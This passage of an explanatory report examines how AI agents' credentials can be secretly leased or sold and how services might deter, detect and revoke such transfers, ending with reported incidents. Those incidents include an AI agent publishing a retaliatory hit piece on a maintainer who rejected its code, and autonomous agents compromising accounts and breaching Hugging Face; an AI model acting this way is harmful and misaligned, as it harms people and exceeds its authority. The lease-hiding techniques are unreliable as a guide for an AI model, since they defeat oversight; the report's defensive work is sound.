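They implemented only some of these. In a test on a real asset, they encumbered a soulbound token issued by Flashbots, a company that does research on Ethereum, but never rented it out. The test shows that the technique works on such a token, but it does not measure demand. A lease of this kind leaves no direct trace on the blockchain, so an investigator reading the public record will see only the original wallet signing as usual.

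Much of the same team had already applied TEEs to vote buying. In *DAO Decentralization* (2023), Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues built two prototypes of a "Dark DAO", which secretly pays voters if and only if they vote as directed. They did not consider it a current threat because a few large holders decided most DAO votes, so a briber had little need to pay smaller holders. The same reasoning applies to agents, so renting many small credentials becomes worthwhile only when services give real power to people who hold one each.

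Encumbrance restricts Mara less firmly on an ordinary trading service than on a blockchain. Whoever controls the key to a blockchain wallet controls the wallet, and there is no support staff to restore the owner's access. The trading account is in Mara's name, and she could log in during the lease and cancel the agent's key. To stop her, the program would have to control her login and every means of recovering it, and she could still try to regain access by showing the service her passport. Dan also depends on the TEE to protect its secrets, but researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs, especially when they had physical access to the machine.

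The closest published case involving an agent's account is TEE_HEE, an AI agent described in Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*. It ran in a TEE and had exclusive control of its own X account. Its developers owned the account and used the TEE to lock themselves out, so that they could prove no human was writing its posts after setup. They were not renting the account to anyone. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes something nearer to a loan, although the borrower was not an AI agent. Volunteers let a character called Bobu post from their X accounts as part of a magic show. X's permissions would have let Bobu's app post anything and follow or unfollow anyone, so the organisers used a TEE to restrict it to the one post they needed.

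Together these experiments provide most of what someone would need to lease out an agent's social media account. Neither shows that people are renting out agents this way, but a lack of reported cases would be only weak evidence that it isn't happening, because those involved would try to hide it.

### Proving complete knowledge

An ordinary proof of possession can't detect encumbrance, because the program in the TEE can sign whatever the service asks for. Complete knowledge is a stronger property, which means that someone has unrestricted access to the key and could copy or publish it, or sign anything with it.

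D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026), in *SPoCK*, explain the idea behind the existing proofs, which is to make the prover do more computing than a TEE could manage. One version, which Kelkar and colleagues published in 2024, builds on a method of Marc Fischlin's. In simplified form, if Mara's private key is *x*, her computer picks a secret random number *k* and commits to it. It then tries many values of *c*, calculates

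*z* = *k* + *cx*

for each one, and hashes the result until it finds a hash with a required pattern, such as a long run of zeros. The service checks the winning attempt, which reveals nothing about *x* by itself. But anyone who sees two attempts can calculate *x*, by the same arithmetic that exposes someone who shows a single-use credential twice. If *k* is 3 and *x* is 7, for example, the first two attempts are 10 and 17, and the difference is the key.

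If the service demands more hashes than a TEE could calculate in the time allowed, the program holding an encumbered key must send some of the work to an outside machine. That machine receives a great many attempts, so its operator can work out the key. Honest users have to do the same hashing. Earlier designs suggested that they use outdated Bitcoin mining machines, which few people have at home.

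D'Antona and colleagues make the prover calculate the hashes in sequence instead, so that each can start only after the previous one finishes. This takes far fewer hashes and might run on standard hardware. It works best against people who have split a key among themselves, because they would have to exchange messages at every step. A TEE avoids that delay, so D'Antona and colleagues also propose a version that needs a large amount of memory throughout. That version may not stay effective, because Intel's protected memory was limited to 128 megabytes when Puddu and colleagues built their prototype, but newer server processors can protect an entire virtual machine.

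*Liquefaction* itself recommends proofs of complete knowledge as a countermeasure, using an existing TEE-based tool. These proofs use the hardware for the opposite purpose, running an attested program to confirm that its user has full access to the key.

Once someone has read the key, encumbering it later won't reassure Dan, because he can't know whether a copy exists. One proof per key is therefore enough, provided the service demands another whenever Mara replaces the key. The proof doesn't show whether Mara, Dan or both have read the key. The proof hinders renting only by sending them back to the first kind of lease, in which each can cheat the other.

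### A conflict with secure hardware

The best protection against theft is to keep the key in hardware that will not export it. Mara can't read such a key, so she can't prove complete knowledge of it, even if she has never thought of renting it out. A service that required this proof would force honest customers to keep their keys where malware could copy them.

From outside, a key in Mara's security chip looks much like a key in a rental program, because in both cases the holder can use the key only as the hardware allows. The difference is which program sets the rules for using it. If the service can check an attestation, it could accept keys held by an authenticator it has examined and reject keys held by unknown programs, including one that enforces a lease. This requires hardware that can identify the program, which most laptops lack. It also gives the service, or whoever maintains its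 list of accepted authenticators, power over what software people may run.

Another option is to use two keys. Mara could keep a main key on paper, prove complete knowledge of it when she joins, and use it to authorise or cancel a second key locked in her agent's hardware. A rental program could control the second key but couldn't stop her from cancelling it, so Dan couldn't be sure a long lease would last. He could instead pay for each order separately, as the renters in *TEEvil* do.

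For most services today, the hardware key is the better choice. Stolen credentials already cost companies large sums, while the encumbered lease of an agent has, as far as published evidence shows, only been done in the laboratory. Complete knowledge makes more sense for credentials that are valuable only if one person controls them, such as votes and personhood credentials.

### Following Dan's instructions

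Mara can pass all these checks and still rent out her agent. She keeps the key, the device and the login, and lets the agent follow Dan's instructions.

People already sell their actions online in a similar way. Puddu and colleagues describe "crowdturfing", in which customers pay real users to post reviews, click on advertisements or "like" a page. They considered its reach limited because workers had to perform each task by hand and customers had to check the work. An agent removes most of that labour. Mara can connect a messaging account to her agent once, and it will act on Dan's messages while she sleeps.

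If the service asks for proof of complete knowledge, the owner provides it truthfully. Every signature and log entry is also accurate, because none of them is meant to show whose idea the order was.

Mara also gets much of the protection that encumbrance offered her. She can have ordinary software reject any withdrawal and any order above $500, whatever Dan writes. Dan is in a weaker position, since his money and shares are in her account and she could keep them. He might limit his risk by leaving only a small balance there and settling up each evening, but distrust may still keep his orders small. If he were renting posts or product reviews, he would have much less to lose, because he could see the result before paying. This kind of lease is easiest where the action is public and the account holds nothing of value to the tenant.

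### Why a stricter check fails

The difficulty doesn't come from a flaw in any particular credential. It follows from four premises:

1. The service judges an order by evidence from Mara's side, such as signatures, attestations, selfies and answers to questions.
2. Mara can produce that evidence for any order she is allowed to place.
3. She is willing to produce it for Dan's orders too.
4. She and Dan can communicate without the service seeing.

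For any order Dan wants, Mara can then send the service exactly what she would have sent if the order were her own. If the check accepts her own order with probability *p*, it also accepts the same order sent for Dan with probability *p*. A stricter check lowers both probabilities equally, and they stay equal even with a perfect camera or an unbreakable chip.

The argument is about telling apart two identical orders. Dan may order different things than Mara would have, and a service might notice the change over several months. It would then be inferring the rental from her agent's behaviour, and she could dispute that inference, since people change their minds about what to buy. The argument also doesn't rule out tracing the order to Mara and holding her responsible.

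Security designers often avoid the problem by assuming that the owner is unwilling, which amounts to denying the third premise. Puddu and colleagues give an example from online voting. Some systems let voters create fake credentials that look real, so that someone under threat can surrender a fake one and vote in secret with the real one. This protects voters who want to deceive the person threatening them, but a voter who wants to sell the real credential can prove it is real by handing over the messages from registration.

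### What could weaken the argument

**Live checks.** A service could call Mara at random times and ask her to appear on camera within a few minutes. If she is renting to Dan from home, she will answer about as often as an honest customer would. A broker with 200 recruits would find this harder. At ten calls a month to each recruit, the right person would have to answer promptly 2,000 times, and recruits who had lost interest or changed their phone number would fail the check.

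The caller could also ask why the agent bought a particular share. Mara can't always explain somebody else's decision, so asking this would weaken the second premise. But Dan could send her the answer during the call, and many honest principals couldn't answer either, because they use an agent to avoid choosing each share themselves. Questions about her general aims, how much she can afford to lose and where the money came from would be fairer, but also easier to rehearse.

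Asking Mara to renew her credential at an office once a year wouldn't end her lease, because she could still go. It would expose sales in which the original holder has disappeared, and it would make recruiting people who live far away more expensive. Staff could also take her phone for ten minutes while they asked their questions, so that she and Dan couldn't communicate.

The visit could also make encumbrance harder. The rental program in *Liquefaction* needs to create the key itself, so the service could instead create Mara's new key at the counter and let her read it. Dan would then know that she might have a copy. In voting, registering in person can prevent a seller from obtaining the messages that prove a credential is real, and buyers who can't tell real credentials from fakes have less reason to pay. That defense depends on the secret ballot and wouldn't work for a trading credential,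 because Dan would soon discover a fake when his shares didn't arrive.

**Decoys.** Services can also seek evidence that doesn't come from the owner, which breaks the first premise. Puddu and colleagues suggest that a social network could pose as a renter and pay for "likes" on a page reachable only by private link. The network could then identify every account that likes the page as rented. It could also offer decoy accounts for rent, whose posts no one else would see. Both tactics cost money, and renters can adapt by checking results from another account or by limiting each processor to one rented account, which would force the network to buy a processor for every decoy. Decoys can catch owners who rent to strangers, but not Mara if Dan is her only tenant.

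A cap on each person's spending works even when the service doesn't know who chose the order. To place $1 million of orders through accounts limited to $5,000 each, Dan needs 200 owners, who would cost him $30,000 a month at Mara's price of $150. If the limit were $500, he would need 2,000 owners. He would probably pay each one less, since each account would be worth less to him, but few people would rent out a credential for a dollar or two, so it would be harder to find enough willing owners. Each additional owner might also fail a live check or report the scheme.

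The cap must apply to the person, however many keys or agents they have. Otherwise Mara could register 20 agents and rent out 20 limits. The cap also restricts honest customers who need to spend more, so a service would have to raise the limit for some of them after closer checks. Their accounts would then be the most valuable to rent.

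## Making a sale cost more than it earns

A spending cap makes Mara's credential worth less to Dan. A service can also increase what Mara stands to lose by leasing it. To do this, the service needs a reasonable chance of tracing misuse to her afterwards, and something it can take from her when it does. It doesn't have to recognise Dan's orders as they arrive.

### When a lease pays

Let *R* be the monthly rent, *q* the chance in any month that someone traces misuse to Mara, and *S* everything she then loses, such as the account, a fine and future business. If she cares only about the average outcome, she leases when

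*R* > *q* × *S*

Suppose the rent is $150 a month, *q* is 2% and *S* is $5,000. Her expected loss is $100 a month, so she leases, with an expected gain of $50. If the service requires a $3,000 deposit that she forfeits when it traces misuse to her, *S* rises to $8,000 and her expected loss rises to $160, so she refuses because the loss is more than the rent.

These numbers are invented, and *q* is the hardest to estimate, because a service knows only about the leases it has caught. The deposit also depends heavily on *q*.

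| Monthly chance of tracing misuse to Mara | Loss that cancels out $150 in rent | Deposit needed if she already stands to lose $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| 1% | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 2% | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 3% | $5,000 | None |
| 5% | $3,000 | None |

At 0.5%, the deposit would be $25,000, five times the agent's $5,000 spending limit, and very few honest customers would pay it. A service that gets better at tracing misuse can require a much smaller deposit from every customer.

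A broker might recruit someone with no savings to register an account. If the recruit has no other use for the account and nothing a court could seize, *S* is close to zero and any rent is worth accepting. A large enough deposit would change that, but the recruit can't afford one, and if the broker pays it, the recruit still has nothing at risk.

The deposit still makes the lease more expensive, because a deposit of *D* adds *qD* to its monthly cost, whoever provides the money. With *q* at 2%, a $3,000 deposit adds $60. Mara would therefore accept $170 a month even with the deposit, and Dan will pay that if her agent earns him $500 a month. To prevent the lease at any rent Dan would pay, the service has to set the total loss high enough that *q* times the loss is at least what the credential is worth to him each month. If it is worth $500 a month, the loss must be at least $25,000.

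Copying also weakens a deposit. If ten tenants each pay Mara $150, she earns $1,500 a month. The chance that at least one of them gets her caught is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, but she can lose her $8,000 only once, so her expected loss is $1,463. Leasing to ten tenants is therefore profitable, even though the deposit was enough to stop her from leasing to one. A shared spending limit would help, because tenants who had to split $5,000 ten ways wouldn't each pay the full $150.

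### Names that cost nothing to drop

Mara loses little from a ban if she can register again the next day. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, when online marketplaces such as eBay were new. In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate gain 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator gains 2, and the victim loses 1. Two players who cheat each other gain nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the players.

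If names are permanent, players can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, so cheating leaves a player worse off. If players can get new names for free, a cheater can come back as a newcomer. Established players can respond by making newcomers "pay their dues", which means that veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who accept it in order to become veterans. Anyone who drops a bad name then has to go through this again.

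This keeps veterans honest, but it lowers the average gain per round from 1 to about 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), or roughly 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable pattern of behaviour does much better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when names are free, at least in their model.

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, but the same fee burdens some people more than others. In one of the paper's examples, a rich player feels a given fee only a hundredth as much as a poor one. Deterring the rich player would take a fee of more than 100 units, but the poor player can expect to gain at most 10 from taking part. A fee low enough for poor players to join would let rich ones cheat and re-register as often as they liked.

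Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single permanent pseudonym in each marketplace, an early version of a personhood credential. They expected most people to be very reluctant to let someone else use their true identity to obtain a pseudonym. But some people have sold their World ID registrations for small sums, which shows that a little money can overcome this reluctance.

The dues also make established names worth buying. A banned operator can avoid months of suspicion by buying or renting one, so the more harshly a market treats newcomers, the more an old account is worth.

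### Names that someone will buy

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their reputation. In his model, if customers can't see when a firm changes hands, there will always be buyers for names, and they will never all be good firms. Hakenes and Peitz (2004), in *Selling Reputation When Going out of Business*, explain why. A competent newcomer can build its own reputation, but an incompetent one can't, so it has a strong interest in buying one. Similarly, a careless operator may value the 200 good reviews of Mara's research agent more than a careful operator would.

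Economists disagree about whether such sales do harm overall. Owners who are about to retire have little reason to keep up their standards unless they can sell their name and would get less for a damaged one. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) addresses this problem, and Friedman and Resnick note that in Tadelis's work the prospect of a private sale keeps owners cooperating until they leave. Filipovich (2000), however, found that in several models with overlapping generations of sellers, trade in names never improved the outcome and sometimes made it worse. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) found mixed effects. Good sellers were more likely to be able to sell their trademark when they retired, but they could expect to earn less from their reputation while they worked.

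The case for open sales is stronger. Hakenes and Peitz describe the sale of a German doctor's practice, where patients can see that the doctor has changed but can judge the new one only after a treatment. Privately insured patients bring in higher fees, and a good doctor will keep them for years while a bad one will soon lose them. Good doctors can therefore afford to outbid bad ones for practices with many such patients, so they end up owning those practices and patients are right to stay. Real patients are more cautious, and on average 30% of those with private insurance leave after a change of owner, according to a German guide that Hakenes and Peitz cite.

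Besides an open sale, this argument assumes that the practice's reputation exists only among its own patients and that a bad doctor gains only slowly from it. Mara's bookkeeping agent, with its 300 regular clients, fits these conditions fairly well. An agent with a public score doesn't, because the score keeps attracting strangers after the old customers have left. The argument also applies poorly if the buyer can steal more in one day than an honest owner would earn in a year, because that buyer can outbid honest buyers.

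### Cashing in a good reputation

An owner can also exploit a reputation without selling it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an operator who, in each period, either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money passing through the agent and restarts under a new identity with almost no reputation. Customers send more business to an agent with a better score and a longer record, so a better reputation raises future fees but also raises the amount the operator can steal.

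An example based on their simulation values shows how the two effects compete. For simplicity, it assumes that reputations change very slowly and that the most successful agents handle $10,000 a month. The operator keeps 6% of that as a fee, could steal 70%, and values a dollar next month at 90 cents today. Starting again under a new identity costs $500, and that identity's small business is worth only $54.

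| Monthly business | Value of staying honest | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | $1,800 | $1,654 |
| $8,000 | $4,800 | $5,154 |

The same operator is honest while the agent is small and steals once the agent succeeds. In general, if *f* is the fee, *θ* the share that the operator could steal and *β* the present value of a dollar received one period later, the temptation to steal grows with reputation when *θ*(1 − *β*) > *f*. If the operator were more patient and valued next month's dollar at 95 cents, honest work would always be worth more than theft.

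A stake, a deposit that grows with the agent's business, can reverse the result. Suppose the operator must stake 20% of the agent's monthly business, and tying up that money costs 3% of the stake each month. At $8,000 of business a month, the stake is $1,600. Honest work is now worth $4,320 and theft $3,549, so the operator stays honest, but the stake reduces the value of honest work by a tenth.

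Gatta and colleagues also find that honest operators put less effort into their service when stakes are larger, because each customer brings in less profit. Paying interest on the stake would reduce both problems. If tying up the money cost more than the fees brought in, honest work would lose money and the stake could defeat its purpose. They leave this case for later research. The model has not been fitted to real operators, so it can be used to identify when reputation might fail, but not to estimate how often it does.

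Gatta and colleagues leave out sales, but the same numbers suggest when a sale would be profitable. Without a stake, an owner who would never steal values the $8,000 business at $4,800. A thief could take $5,600 from it at once, so both would gain from a sale at any price in between. With the 20% stake, the thief's gain falls to $4,000, less than the $4,320 the business is worth to its honest owner, so no price would benefit both.

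### Deposits, delays and insurance

Somebody has to decide when an owner forfeits a deposit. Friedman and Resnick saw this as a drawback compared with an entry fee, which needs no judge. With a credential, the judge must also distinguish an owner who rented it out from one who had it stolen. If services confiscate deposits from theft victims, honest people will have good reason to stay away.

A service might make newcomers wait for full use, for example by limiting a new identity to $100 and raising the limit to $5,000 after six months. If Mara is banned and manages to register again, she loses half a year of normal use, which adds to *S*. Friedman and Resnick call slow registration wasteful because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up, whereas a fee goes to someone. Waiting also does little to deter anyone who can register identities in bulk and leave them to age, as the Twitter merchants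 did.

Another proposal is to reduce an agent's reputation whenever the agent changes hands. Gatta and colleagues found that cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to restart from nothing than when the old identity kept part of its record. That supports wiping the record after misconduct. Wiping it after an honest sale would encourage people to hide sales, just as a ban on transfers would. If a name is worth $10,000 and a declared sale halves its value, hiding the sale saves $5,000. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding it would have to exceed $25,000 to deter this. If a declared sale reduced the value by only a tenth, the penalty would only have to exceed $5,000.

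Insurance can compensate victims when Mara has no money, and it gives the insurer a financial reason to look for leases. But Friedman and Resnick warn of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the loss. If a policy covered 80% of Mara's $8,000 loss, her expected loss would fall from $160 a month to $32, and she would lease again. The policy should therefore pay the victim and let the insurer recover the money from Mara.

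### Limits drawn from trust networks

A market can limit how much anyone entrusts to an agent, instead of punishing a bad owner afterwards. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes a payment system that does this with a network of trust between agents. Each link has a capacity, measured in money. If a buyer has no direct link to a seller, a payment can rely on a chain of links through other agents, provided every link has enough free capacity.

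1. The buyer's software finds one or more chains that can together support the payment.
2. A program on a blockchain checks them, sends the money to the seller and reserves that much capacity on every link.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the program releases the capacity and adds the amount of the payment to a direct link from buyer to seller.
4. If the buyer complains, the program permanently removes the reserved capacity.

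Suppose honest agents have only two links, each with a capacity of $10, to a group of fraudsters. The honest agents can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at any one time, however many identities the group creates and however highly those identities recommend one another. The limit stayed the same in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simpler rules that added up everyone's feedback, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes.

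The limit applies only at any one moment, so losses can still add up over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the program releases the capacity and the fraudster can use it again. Someone who buys a trusted agent would also inherit its links. But those links limit how much a thief can quickly steal with the agent, and therefore how much they would pay for it.

A common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 to process, which is acceptable for a $50 purchase but exceeds the value of a one-cent purchase. The larger problem is that few agents have enough links. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 payments on a network of 1,055 agents and 1,628 links that they built from real Ethereum transactions. The network had too little capacity for 44 of them by any route. Nearly all payments succeeded in larger artificial networks with six links per agent, but nobody knows whether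 real markets will become that well connected.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) uses past payments to rank sellers rather than to limit what buyers can spend. Its data include 66.1 million payments worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days through x402, a system that software uses to pay for online services. The median payment was one cent.

Anduin ranks new sellers by how much spending connects them to a buyer. It starts from the sellers the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money. A fraudster can create customers who pay the fraudster's own agent, but they count only if they also pay sellers the buyer already uses. That money goes to honest businesses, and the fraudster doesn't get it back.

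Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin's rankings on 813 buyers who later tried an established seller that was new to them. The best version ranked the chosen seller first for about 23% of buyers, as did collaborative filtering, a common method that counts the customers two sellers share. But ranking first for all 813 buyers would cost a fraudster $358 under collaborative filtering and $8,259 under Anduin, which is 20% of what those buyers had spent.

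The protection is weaker when a fraudster targets a single buyer who spends heavily. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and a fraudster could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291. Anduin also assumes that the fraudster doesn't control any seller the buyer already uses, and buying one would break that assumption. If faking a top position costs $8,259, a fraudster would save money by buying a genuine one for any lower price.

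### What honest users pay

Each of these measures also falls on people who would never lease or sell a credential.

| Measure | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to a poor user |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Ties up money before the agent has earned any | May keep them out, or make them depend on a broker who lends it |
| Waiting period | Months of low limits, however good the agent is | Needs no cash, but delays income they may need now |
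| Reputation that shrinks at transfer | The buyer of an honest business loses part of its record | The seller gets less for what may be their main asset |
| Insurance | High premiums, because the insurer has no record to go on | Premiums take a larger share of their income, and insurers may refuse them |
| AgentValve | A new seller pays a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives, so $50 of capacity costs $50 | A small fee buys only a small limit |
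| Anduin | New buyers get no rankings, and new sellers have none until a connected customer tries them | No fee, but few past purchases mean few recommendations |

It seems safer for services to raise the deposit along with the limit, asking for little or nothing at low limits, than to waive it for operators with long, clean records. In the example based on *Tempting the Agent*, the operator with a reason to steal or sell was the one handling $8,000 a month, who would probably have the better record. Raising the deposit gradually would also mean that a poor newcomer could start with small jobs and build up the deposit from what the agent earns.

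## Noticing a change of hands, cutting off access and tracing an action

Deposits and spending caps will discourage some owners, but not all, from passing on their agents. So a service also needs ways to notice when an agent has a new controller, stop the agent, and find out who was directing it when something went wrong.

### Signs of a new controller

If Dan takes over Mara's agent, he may run it from a different place, fund it from a different source and give it different work. But each of these changes can also have an innocent cause.

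| Signal | What a new controller might do | What an honest owner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Run the agent on another server | Switch cloud providers |
| Payment | Add money from a new source, or withdraw to a new account | Change banks |
| Task mix | Trade in different shares, or much more often | Change strategy, or give a better model harder work |
| Instruction style | Write in another language or tone | Dictate instructions, or let an assistant write them |

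Few companies can see all four. The trading service sees orders and payments, while the agent's host and the model supplier receive Mara's instructions.

A model update can make an agent look as if it has a new controller when it doesn't. The new model may word its messages differently, use tools in another order, or finish jobs that the old one abandoned. Some owners change models often. The operator of MJ Rathbun, an agent that contributed code to open-source projects, rotated it among several AI models, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

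Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when few agents change hands. If a fraction *π* of agents change hands in a month, and the detector flags a fraction *d* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of its alerts that are correct is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose 50 of a service's 10,000 agents change hands, and the detector flags 80% of them and 2% of the others. It raises 40 correct alerts and 199 false ones, so about one alert in six is correct. If a model update makes it flag 30% of the agents that haven't changed hands, it raises 2,985 false alerts, and only about one alert in 76 is correct. These rates are invented, and a service would need to measure its own. It could estimate the detection rate by secretly handing some test agents to new controllers and counting how many the detector flags, though this will overstate the rate if the testers don't try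 to hide the change.

Comparing each agent with others that received the same update would remove many false alarms. If they all become wordier on the same day, the update is the likely cause. Dan could exploit this by taking over the agent on the day of an update. He could also direct the agent from the day Mara registers it, so there would be no change to notice.

An alert therefore justifies questioning the account holder, but not closing the account. The service could temporarily lower the agent's spending limit and ask Mara to confirm what has changed. Payment changes probably deserve the most attention, because whoever rents a trading agent wants the profits. But if Mara withdraws the money to her own bank account and pays Dan from there, only the bank will see that payment.

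### Re-checking at set events

Some changes, most importantly a change of owner, justify a new check even if the agent's behaviour looks normal. The new owner should pass the identity check, and the service should replace every key. *AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026), a single-author proposal for labelling agents' actions, goes further and gives the agent a new ID whenever its owner changes. Unless the new ID links to the old one, this gives honest sellers the same reason to hide a sale as a ban on transfers would.

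Switching the agent to a new model doesn't change who Mara is, so the service has little reason to ask for her passport again. She should confirm that she made the change, and the service may want to test that the agent still respects its limits. If the agent's spending limit goes up, the service should recheck her identity and where the money comes from.

Companies also need a procedure for when the employee who set up an agent leaves. If the agent runs on the employee's own login, closing the login may stop work the company depends on. If it runs on an API key, the agent may keep running with nobody in charge, and the former employee may still have a copy of the key. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to a named owner and managing it in the same system as staff accounts. The company can then make handing over agents part of an employee's departure. The successor should replace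 the keys and confirm that the company still needs each agent.

### Agents with no owner

An agent can keep running after everyone responsible for it has left or forgotten about it. Sub-agents can also continue unseen after someone shuts down the agent that started them. Reid and colleagues recommend giving agents a maximum lifespan, so that an abandoned one eventually stops by itself, and limiting how many sub-agents can run and how much they can consume.

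It can be hard to tell how many agents have no owner. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues. Many of those agents may have had an attentive owner who ran dozens of them.

The safest default is for an agent's authority to lapse unless a named person renews it, perhaps every three months. An abrupt stop could do harm if the agent pays staff or orders medicine, so the company should first warn a deputy, then block new commitments, and finally cancel the credentials. Hood proposes refusing any request that doesn't name an owner, and giving the lowest level of trust to an agent whose named owner can't be found. Neither rule would prevent someone from naming a nominee as the owner, because a nominee can be found.

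### Cutting off access

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. In the case described earlier, a thief ran up a bill of nearly $1 million for AI models in under eight hours. At that rate, about $2,080 a minute, a stolen token that expired after 15 minutes would limit the loss to about $31,000. This limit doesn't hold if the thief also steals the refresh token, which the agent uses to get new access tokens.

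The table assumes the same rate of spending and a victim who notices after two hours.

| What the thief has | When access ends | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| A 15-minute token | When it expires | About $31,000 |
| The token and its refresh token | Up to 15 minutes after the victim cancels the refresh token | About $281,000 |
| An API key that the service checks at every request | As soon as the victim cancels it | About $250,000 |

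A company that switches from API keys to short-lived tokens but leaves the refresh token in the same file therefore gains little protection against this thief. It should keep the refresh token somewhere else, or tie it to a key in secure hardware. The authorisation server can also replace the refresh token every time the agent uses it and treat reuse of an old one as a sign of copying. This also catches some leases. If Mara sends Dan a copy and both of them use it, one will soon present an old token and the server can cut off both.

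API keys have other drawbacks. According to API Evangelist, a website about programming interfaces, a draft standard for agents' credentials calls fixed API keys an "antipattern", partly because they are hard to replace. The draft requires credentials to have an expiry date.

To stop a token before it expires, the issuer can publish a revocation list, which takes effect at each service when that service next downloads it. A list downloaded once a day is almost useless for a 15-minute token, which will usually expire before the next download, but it is very useful for a certificate that lasts a year. Alternatively, the service can check with the issuer on every request. Revocation then takes effect at once, but the issuer learns which services the agent uses, and if the issuer's server fails, every agent that depends on it stops. A reasonable compromise is to check only before expensive or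 irreversible actions.

Cancelling a credential also has to interrupt work already under way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone corrects the limit to $10,000. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A fresh check just before the purchase would have prevented this. A cooling-off period before the deal became final would have given the company another chance to stop it.

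### Reaching sub-agents and other services

When Mara cancels her trading agent's authority, the bond sub-agent must stop too. Reid and colleagues propose recursive shutdown, in which an agent that is shutting down tells its sub-agents to do the same. This works for an orderly shutdown, but not if the main agent has crashed or if an attacker controls it and blocks the message. It would be safer for the authorisation server to record which tokens came from which, and to cancel the main agent's token and all those derived from it.

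A cancellation can spread slowly if each agent checks only whether the one above it is still authorised. With four levels of sub-agents, each checking every five minutes, a cancellation may take up to 20 minutes to reach the lowest level. If they all check Mara's original authorisation instead, the longest delay is five minutes.

Her agent may also hold credentials from services that the authorisation server doesn't control. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from an industry group called the OpenID Foundation, can help by giving one company a way to tell another that it has ended a session or that someone has changed a credential. But the sender must know whom to tell. Reid and colleagues point out that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might accept a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Decentralised systems rely on short expiry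 times instead, which suit long-running agents badly because someone has to keep reissuing their credentials.

Alerts can also do harm. A competitor able to send false ones could shut down Mara's bookkeeping agent at every client's office at once. Services should accept alerts only from issuers they recognise, and should normally respond by pausing the agent and contacting Mara.

### An agent nobody claimed

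In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent then published an 1,100-word attack on him. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how Shambaugh tried to find out who was behind it.

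Shambaugh first asked the public for ways to analyse the agent's activity. A reader, Robert Lehmann, sent him a spreadsheet showing how to collect its actions on GitHub, the site where it submitted code. Shambaugh then compiled a fuller record, which showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, but the record could not show whether a person had told it to retaliate. He also plotted its activity by time of day. Since the agent was often replying to other people, he concluded that the pattern probably reflected when American users were awake and so didn't show where the operator lived.

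Asking the agent didn't help either. It posted a comment saying that its operator had told it to stop arguing with people, but also that it had deployed itself. It kept submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh asked everyone running an agent on the same software, OpenClaw, to check whether this one was theirs. To rule out impostors, he asked the owner to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would prove that the sender controlled the account at that moment, though a thief or a buyer could pass the same test.

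The operator came forward in mid-February but remained anonymous, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. It switched between models from different suppliers, so "no one company had the full picture", in Shambaugh's words, quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The operator then deleted the virtual machine and the server, which removed much of the evidence an investigator would have wanted. Shambaugh received an explanation only because the operator chose to give one, and he still had no name to put in a legal complaint.

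OpenAI was eventually identified as the source of July's accidental attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, but again not from the victim's records. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. Its investigation suggested that the attacker was using software built for security research, but didn't establish whose it was. The agents had also probed the site weeks earlier through two user accounts they had compromised, according to The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026), so Hugging Face would have identified the wrong people if it had relied on the names on those accounts.

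Rescana's *OpenAI Autonomous Agent Exploits Hugging Face Data Pipeline* says the intrusion took place on 11–13 July and OpenAI found supporting evidence on 18–19 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI disputed Reuters' account of the delay, telling the news agency that it contained "several inaccuracies" but not identifying them, according to Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*.

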